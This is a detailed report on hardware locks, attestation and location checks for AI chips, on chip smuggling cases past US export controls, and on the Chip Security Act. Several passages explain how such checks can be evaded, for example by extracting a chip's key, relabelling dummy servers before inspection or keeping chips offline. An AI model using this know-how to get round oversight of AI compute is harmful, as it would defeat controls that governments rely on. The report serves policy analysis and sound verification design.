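The writer Cory Doctorow had predicted this sort of trouble in a talk in Berlin in December 2011, *The Coming War on General Computation*. He argued that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except those someone dislikes. The closest substitute, he said, is a computer with spyware that watches what the owner does and stops forbidden programs. Because the owner would want to remove the spyware, it must also hide or resist removal. Doctorow concluded that rules against particular programs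 lead to surveillance and control of everyone who owns a computer.

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 supports part of this argument. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's results will have a given property. Software can still recognise many forbidden programs, but people can rewrite them to look different.

A licence for a whole chip avoids the difficulty because it limits how much the chip computes, whatever the computation is for. Petrie thinks this would probably make licensing simpler to build than Nvidia's limiter. The authority would judge the owner before issuing a licence, and the chip would only have to count its operations.

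The same difficulty arises when the authority wants to allow some AI work and forbid the rest, as the draft treaty would. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work. An authority could instead approve each program, as console makers do, but AI developers constantly change their programs and would need approval for every change.

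*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more flexible device. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data. The design would be public so that owners could check it for hidden functions. That answers Doctorow's worry about secret software, but the owner still loses control of the machine. Petrie and his colleagues also concede that the processor couldn't always distinguish good uses from bad ones. A search for security flaws involves the same computation whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them.

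Doctorow's objection is weakest for large data centres. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, and monitoring their machines is much less intrusive than monitoring people's laptops. But these companies rent computing power to others, so their customers' work would need protection.

The objection becomes stronger if training moves out of data centres. Ansari cites the scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing. Governing AI would therefore require control of all such computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. It isn't clear whether this method can keep up with the largest data centres. If it can, a lock on AI chips alone would miss many of the machines used for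 training, and the authority would face the choice Doctorow described.

### Who would attack the lock?

Ansari divides attackers into three groups by their resources. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing protections, properly applied, could stop most of them. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware, though probably only on a limited number of chips. Ansari doubts that blocks of 40,000 transistors have enough room for the defences needed against these groups.

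Governments are the most capable attackers. A specialist state laboratory could realistically take apart and alter individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. He worries more that a state could plant a weakness at a design firm or factory, so that every chip in a production run would carry it. To guard against this, Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

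The attestation systems in today's commercial servers mainly protect customers from one another and from network attacks. Their makers generally don't promise that they will resist sophisticated physical attacks. In 2025 several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat such attestation using inexpensive equipment.

Ansari thinks designers should aim for tamper-evident chips, which show that an attack has taken place, rather than tamper-proof chips, which would withstand every attack. Inspectors could find the damage or notice that a chip no longer matched its entry in the register. He compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect cheating but can't physically prevent it.

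Tamper evidence works for declared chips, which inspectors can examine. It does little about a chip in a secret building, where nobody sees the broken seal, and it doesn't restrain a government that has decided to leave the agreement openly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) makes the same distinction. It says tamper evidence is enough to check what an owner has already done with a chip, but that guaranteeing what the owner will do in future requires a chip that permanently disables itself before an attacker can get past the lock.

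Against smugglers, even an imperfect lock is useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents licences and tamper resistance as ways to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, alongside export controls. The smuggler's sum shows why. If unlocking costs a share *u* of the chip's original price, the buyer will pay that much less for it, and smuggling stays profitable only while the share of shipments seized satisfies

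*p* < (*m* − *u*) / (1 + *m* − *u*).

If smuggled hardware sells at a 50% premium, a smuggler can lose one shipment in three and still break even. An unlocking cost of 30% of the original price lowers that limit to one in six. If unlocking costs more than the premium, smuggling doesn't pay even when every shipment gets through.

### The chips already sold

None of this applies to chips sold without locks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add secure hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would stay useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. On that estimate, the change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer started work.

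Even then, the old chips would be slow only in comparison with newer ones. They would still perform as many operations as before, which matters under a fixed limit like the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 could complete about 700 runs of that size a day. Wear and breakdowns would gradually reduce this capacity, but new unlocked chips will keep adding to it until locked chips go on sale.

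A firmware update could lock some of these chips much sooner. According to Nvidia's documents, the H100 already checks signed firmware and rejects outdated versions, so Petrie thinks it could support a basic form of licensing. Governments could order owners to install the update, or make it a condition of buying more chips. Companies that depend on Nvidia would probably comply, but smugglers and secret projects would have no reason to.

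Manufacturers could also attach extra hardware to existing chips and seal both in an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be faster than waiting for new designs, although an attacker might find it easier to separate the added part from the chip. The authority would still need the register and the search for hidden sites to find the existing chips.

New chip production could also undo the system. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing unlocked ones. China has already begun making its own AI chips through Huawei, and a lock that the United States required on Nvidia's chips would not affect Huawei's.

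## The smuggling of AI chips past American export controls

The United States relies on export law to keep its best chips out of China, because no AI chip on sale today needs regular permission to keep running. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences and investigates unlicensed shipments.

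At first Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so escaped the rule. BIS closed that loophole in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the agency replaced its test of connection speed with one of performance density, which compares a chip's computing power with its size. It also extended licensing to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were routing chips through other countries. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore still needed no licence. The US government has since reversed its policy on weaker chips several times, but Nvidia's most powerful ones remain banned.

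### From the server maker to China

The most detailed public record of chip smuggling comes from a case against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. The account below is what prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

Brokers with customers in China worked with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office. The two men told a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in its own name. That company and the defendants then produced false papers stating that it would use the servers itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to the front company. A freight firm repacked them in unmarked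 boxes and sent them to China.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the front company appeared to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

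The auditors expected to see servers, so the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working copies. Some of these copies appeared again when a Commerce Department officer inspected in December 2025. Before the visit, surveillance cameras filmed a broker and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", loosening labels and serial numbers with a hair dryer and sticking them onto the copies.

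An inspector can't detect this kind of fraud by comparing labels with a list. Attestation might have exposed it, because responding to a random challenge requires a key sealed inside a chip, and an empty case has no chip.

The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice says how much was diverted to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when the total was at least $510 million worth, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. At the price in another case described below, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s, enough to repeat GPT-4's training run in 40 days. The actual number of chips was probably lower, because some of the servers held newer and more expensive ones.

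### Charges and pleas

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

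Also in October, police arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. He allegedly told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies there to send the goods on. One purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them leaving for Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The newspaper also reports that in 2025 prosecutors charged the two owners of another Californian firm, ALX Solutions, with illegally exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges in both cases.

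Taiwan brought its first known case over AI chips in August 2026. Its prosecutors charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, with sending 74 servers to China. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, while another 56 never left Taiwan.

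The sellers were supposed to visit any customer who ordered this many servers. According to 張's *輝達高階主管涉案*, a Chinese-language account of the indictment, the buyer claimed to have rented space in a data centre that lacked the necessary power, racks and network capacity. The buyer produced a price quotation instead of a lease, and the sale went ahead. Prosecutors say insiders at several companies along the supply chain let the servers through.

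A second Taiwanese indictment, in late September, concerned different goods, chips for radar and electronic warfare. The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts 10 for alleged resale of US chips to China* reports that ten people allegedly posed as buyers for Taiwan's weapons institute to obtain them. Prosecutors say the scheme began in 2017, about nine years before the charges.

These cases show that investigators can trace a scheme after the fact, but the servers in the Super Micro case reached China months before anyone was charged. To stop a forbidden training run, an authority would have to act while the chips were in transit or soon after they arrived.

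### How many chips get through?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, forecast the trade before much of it existed. Its *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) examined how smugglers might buy chips in other countries and move them into China, then simulated the two routes that seemed most likely to carry large numbers. The simulated totals ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips, and the paper concluded that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year.

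Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In 2023, they had given even odds that more than 12,500 would be smuggled that year.

Researchers used press investigations and online advertisements to estimate quantities such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year. On three Chinese websites, they found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Among listings that gave stock figures, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If the other listings had similar stock, the total would be roughly 100,000 chips. Some of the listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would never appear on a public website.

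Many of the press reports rely on smugglers and dealers, who may exaggerate, but the court cases now offer a partial check. If the front company in the Super Micro case had bought only H100 servers at Lui's price, $2.5 billion would have paid for about 71,000 chips over two years. That is an upper limit for one scheme, but it makes a national total above 100,000 a year believable.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggling supplied about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired in 2024, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. A laboratory with 140,000 H100s in one place could repeat GPT-4's training run in four days and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks, but in practice the smuggled chips go to many buyers.

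### The price of a smuggled chip

Black-market prices offer another way to judge the enforcement. Grunewald and Fist describe a buyer in eastern China who ordered 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian broker for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. A server usually holds eight chips, so that is $400,000 a server. Lui's purchase order works out at $281,000 a server. If the Malaysian broker paid about the same, the premium was 42%. For the share of shipments seized, the smuggler's sum then gives

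*p* < 0.42 / 1.42 ≈ 0.30.

The smuggler could therefore lose three shipments in ten and still break even. If getting caught also cost twice the value of the shipment, the break-even loss rate would fall to about one in eight. The penalty could be much heavier for people within reach of American courts, because the main American charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

The two prices come from different deals, and the true premium may be smaller. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 weren't much more expensive than legal ones in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. At a 10% premium, a smuggler would lose money if the authorities seized more than one shipment in eleven, even before paying for freight and brokers. If smugglers can stay in business on such a small margin, they probably lose few shipments.

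The Taiwanese group did much worse, losing 56 of its 130 servers, or 43%. It would have needed a premium of 76% to break even, and it may have had one. HeadTopics' *台湾法人社員らエヌビディア半導体中国密輸で起訴、日本経由も*, a Japanese news summary, puts the illegal proceeds at $21.2 million, or $287,000 for each server that reached China, but it doesn't explain which costs the prosecutors deducted. It also reports that officials stopped the 56 servers because of faulty paperwork for a shipment to Japan. With better forged documents, the group might have got them through.

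### Chips diverted at the factory

Huawei obtained far more computing power through another company's orders. American rules barred the chip manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered chips from TSMC that later turned up in those processors.

Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million of these dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about a quarter of the processors fail during packaging, so the supply was enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million working 910Cs. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' China committee, also speaks of "millions" of dies. He says Huawei obtained them in 2023 and 2024 and calls Sophgo its front company.

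| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| The most smuggled chips China should get in a year, in CNAS's view in 2023 | Tens or hundreds |
| H100s needed to train GPT-4 in three months | 6,400 |
| Smuggled into China in 2024, median estimate | 140,000 |
| Huawei processors that TSMC's dies could supply | 750,000 to 1.1 million |
| H20s, a weaker model Nvidia designed for China, sold legally in 2024 | 1 million |

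These chips differ in speed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable as computing power. Still, one false customer at one factory probably added more to China's supply than all the smugglers of 2024, which suggests that a chokepoint makes control easier only if the people running it know who their customers are.

Because there are so few chip factories, they are also easier to bring into compliance than smuggling networks. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule for chip manufacturers and packaging firms. They must now assume that any chip made with 16-nanometre technology or better is a controlled AI processor unless the customer qualifies for an exemption. Moolenaar says manufacturers have generally complied, but a government announcement in May 2025 left them unsure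 whether the rule still applied in full.

### Six officers for half of Asia

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and it spent $55 million on enforcement in 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist. That money had to cover every controlled product, from machine tools to chemicals. The agency had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia, along with Australia and its neighbours. As of May 2024, it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit its investigations inside China.

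Smugglers' profits from three reported cases in 2024 exceeded the agency's enforcement budget for the year. Investigators may need years to expose a shell company that anyone can set up within days for a few thousand dollars.

BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on foreign buyers in 2021, across all kinds of goods. CNAS calculated that random inspections could detect large-scale chip smuggling with fewer than that. Suppose a register lists *S* exported chips, of which *N* have been smuggled away. A randomly chosen chip is where it should be with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, so the chance that *n* inspections all miss the smuggling is (1 − *N*/*S*)^*n*. For that chance to be no more than 10%,

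*n* ≥ ln 0.1 / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

If 10,000 of a million exported chips were missing, 229 inspections would be enough to detect that some were gone. Repeating them every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, and CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost roughly $11 million. If the stock grew to 10 million chips, detecting the same number of missing chips would take about 5,000 inspections a year.

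This works only if the register is complete and inspectors examine real chips. BIS had no such register in 2023, and the Super Micro case shows that dummy servers can fool inspectors who visit a warehouse. CNAS suggested that owners mail the selected chips at short notice to an American government office, where staff would plug them in and check their identity.

For now BIS depends mostly on companies to check their own customers. Grunewald and Fist point out that an exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, which gives sellers a reason not to ask too many questions. A company can also have a strict policy while some of its salespeople help smugglers, as prosecutors allege at Super Micro and Nvidia's Taiwan office.

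Foreign governments can help, but they enforce their own laws. Breaking American export rules isn't a crime in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*, so prosecutors there rely on charges such as forgery, fraud and breach of trust. In the AI server case, the longest sentence they could seek was five years.

### Renting chips abroad

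A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent time on them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the customer. In May 2025 the bureau warned only that training models for Chinese companies might be a sign of forbidden military use.

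Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia to serve this demand. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but smuggling was often unnecessary when customers there could use the chips remotely and, apparently, legally.

BIS moved to close this route in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule covers chips already installed and counts linked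 data centres together. Existing providers had 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier must presume the use is forbidden, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

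With 750 H100s, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 39 days, and one the size of GPT-4's takes about two years. A company could perhaps rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected providers, but this would be much less useful for training a large model than for running finished ones.

BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to regulate it at all, and its *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to grant that power. The American government was also divided over the rule. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it and wrote the text.

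A similar dispute concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*, the Justice Department is investigating possible export violations connected with the company, and the Treasury secretary has accused the Commerce Department of obstructing efforts to blacklist it. Megaspeed says it runs a legitimate business and that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its supply chain.

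Renting does have one advantage for an authority, because the chips stay in a known building, where the provider can check the customer and cut off access. If the new rule works, some Chinese customers will give up or buy from Huawei, but others will be willing to pay more for smuggled chips, which nobody can switch off.

### Have the controls failed?

In a May 2025 interview, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) reports his claim that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% without stopping China from developing its own chips. Nvidia had lost billions of dollars in sales, so he had an interest in criticizing the controls, but independent critics also have doubts. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread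 and that better algorithms reduce the need for advanced chips. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced highly competitive models at much lower cost than its American rivals.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the export controls than it seems. It trained the models that made it famous on H800 chips, which were legal to buy until October 2023 and only 10% to 30% slower than the unrestricted versions, according to Grunewald and Fist. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

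Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity at just over 5%. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, but adding a million smuggled H100s, the draft treaty authors' highest estimate, would raise it only to about 10%. The controls don't account for the whole gap with American companies, which also spend far more on data centres. But Chinese developers clearly want Nvidia's chips. Grunewald and Fist found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

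The controls have probably slowed the growth of China's computing power so far, but they have not kept out large numbers of banned chips. That may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it would not be enough to enforce the draft treaty. A thousand H100s could exceed the treaty's training limit in a month, and smugglers probably delivered more than a hundred times that many chips in 2024.

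## The American plan to track exported chips, and who would trust it

To catch smugglers sooner, the US government would need a record of where exported chips should be and a way to check that they are still there. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could provide both. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a companion bill in the House a week later. If the act passes, one government could keep a worldwide register of advanced chips, though only of those that leave US territory.

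Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December, Eastland reports in Business Standard. The final text was unpublished, and both chambers and the president still had to approve the package. It will probably pass, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

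### How the bill became looser

As first written, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required every exported AI chip to have a way of confirming its location. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version 42–0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had announced the Super Micro indictment, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) compares the two versions.

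| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country |
| Deadline for it | 180 days | 1 year |
| Duty to report diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| After the study | The Commerce Department must require any it finds appropriate, within 2 more years | The department may require them, within 2 more years |
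| Register of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |

Under the March text, the Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms, including inspections or inventories at the customer's site, sworn statements from companies, and "pings", in which the chip signals its location when it goes online. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review judged pings the hardest option to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest. The bill's sponsors reportedly made few changes before it went into the defence package. Eastland describes the result as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

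Rehman mainly objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move or replace what it wants to hide, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the point, since the defendants allegedly had time to relabel dummy servers before an official's visit. The Commerce Department could fix this without another vote in Congress, because the wording does not prevent it from choosing random dates.

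The deadlines are harder to change. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones in December 2030. By then, a chip exported in 2027 would be well behind the newest chips.

The register would also have large gaps. The requirements apply when a chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes hands within a foreign country. Chips in American data centres would not be covered, and chips already abroad would be added only when somebody resold or moved them. Under the May 2025 text, the department "may" keep a register and "may" demand the information it needs from exporters. Rehman wants Congress to make the register compulsory, partly because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty.

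### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can't prove its location just by reporting it, because its owner could make it report a false location. A better method is to time the chip's attestation. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most

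distance = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* kilometres

away. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an inspector who suspected a cheat of using a radio link would allow 1,500 km instead.

The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip can appear farther away than it is, but not closer. Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Singapore, about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even if the owner uses radio. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within one millisecond to rule out China.

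That leaves little time for the chip to produce its signature, and every millisecond this takes adds 100 km to the possible distance. Indirect internet routes and queues add further delay. The authority would need servers near where it expects to find chips, and could narrow down a chip's location by combining measurements from several servers. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

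A slow reply may be due to network congestion rather than someone having moved the chip. A fast reply proves only that something holding the chip's key is nearby, so if a smuggler extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Even a genuine reply doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so the method can't detect a Chinese company renting it remotely.

A chip that stays offline sends no reply but can still train models. The March text therefore requires a report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Some chips will send no reply for innocent reasons, such as being broken, in transit or switched off. If this were true of 1% of a million exported chips, 10,000 would be unresponsive at any time, and a smuggler could try to hide stolen chips among them. A thousand chips from one customer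 that all stopped replying in the same week would still attract attention.

The inspectors would then know which customer to visit, but the chips might already be in China and would still work. The bill doesn't require a lock that stops chips from running without a signed licence. Foster plans to propose such a lock next year, according to Infobae.

### "Potentially infeasible"

When the House committee took up the bill, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, disagrees. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine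 asked about his account.

In May 2025, independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Two sources also told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, used similar technology to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

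Nvidia then weakened the association's case. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The company said it aimed to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of any AI chips being diverted, according to Fortune.

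Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. A program on each server sends data about the hardware to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are in an authorised place. The system covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of the millions in use.

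The software can confirm the identity of Nvidia's two newest generations of chips by attestation. It also works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For Hopper chips, Nvidia has to rely more on software running on the customer's own server. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery, but it hasn't said when the requirement will start or how it will check locations during audits.

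Nvidia can probably tell which country an honest customer's chips are in. But the system is still "untested", as the association put it, against customers who try to deceive it, and those are the customers the bill is meant to catch.

### China's suspicions

The Chip Security Act caused distrust long before it came close to passing. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden means of access or control) in the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

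The regulator published no technical evidence, and it had another motive, because the Chinese government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia denied the allegation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no back doors or kill switches and never should. But Chinese buyers had no easy way to check, and the proposal in Congress made the accusation more believable.

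The Financial Times reported that the same regulator told Chinese technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for their market. Domestic production has since grown quickly. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). That article is by a former congressman who opposes the Chip Security Act, but the trend fits Epoch AI's finding that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power.

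An American register would contain none of these chips. If each does half as much useful work as an H100, the 572,000 could together complete about ten 10^24 FLOP training runs a day. This growth shows how large a supply could remain outside a system that one government runs and its main rival rejects. Tracking didn't cause the growth, since no tracking law was in force and the US had already banned sales of its best chips to China.

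The former congressman helped set a precedent in 1998, when he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, advertised as "ITAR-free" after the name of the rules. Congress allowed a partial reversal about 14 years later. Foreign buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, because American companies design most of the best chips and China still needs much of what Huawei makes. They may have more choice once Chinese production exceeds Chinese demand.

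### The Clipper chip

In the post, Reber cited an earlier American attempt to build government access into a chip. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government listen if it had legal authority. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, designed the chip and kept the encryption method secret.

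Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two halves and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. Before the call began, the chip sent a short block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's permanent key.

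Police who intercepted a call could read the serial number, request the two halves of the permanent key and use them to recover the temporary key. The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the access field passed a test, to stop people from leaving the field out.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a flaw in that test in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The test relied on a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data to reveal errors or changes. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random access field would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. Finding one that passed took about 42 minutes on the device Blaze tested. The receiving chip would accept this field, but it was useless to the police. The delay made the trick inconvenient for telephone calls, but it was practical for email and stored files.

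The lack of buyers hurt the project more than the flaw did. Civil liberties groups opposed it, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy a device whose keys the US government held. Using the chip was voluntary, and other encryption programs were available for free. The Justice Department was the only large customer for Clipper telephones, and by 1996 the project had effectively ended.

AI chips differ in two ways that favour the regulator. Nobody can replace an H100 with a free program, and a key that only signs location checks doesn't give anyone access to a customer's data. But early versions of the Chip Security Act went beyond location, and the May 2025 text called for the Commerce Department to study ways to check what chips are running and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. A foreign buyer who knows of that text and of Foster's next bill could reasonably expect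 a tracker to become an off-switch later.

### Washington changes its mind

Foreign buyers also have to consider how the US government might use its power over chips in future. Its recent record is erratic.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the "diffusion rule", which extends licensing of AI chips to the whole world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20 to China unless it grants a licence |
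| May 2025 | It cancels the diffusion rule two days before companies have to comply |
| July 2025 | It says it will license the H20 after all, and the next month Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government gets 25% |
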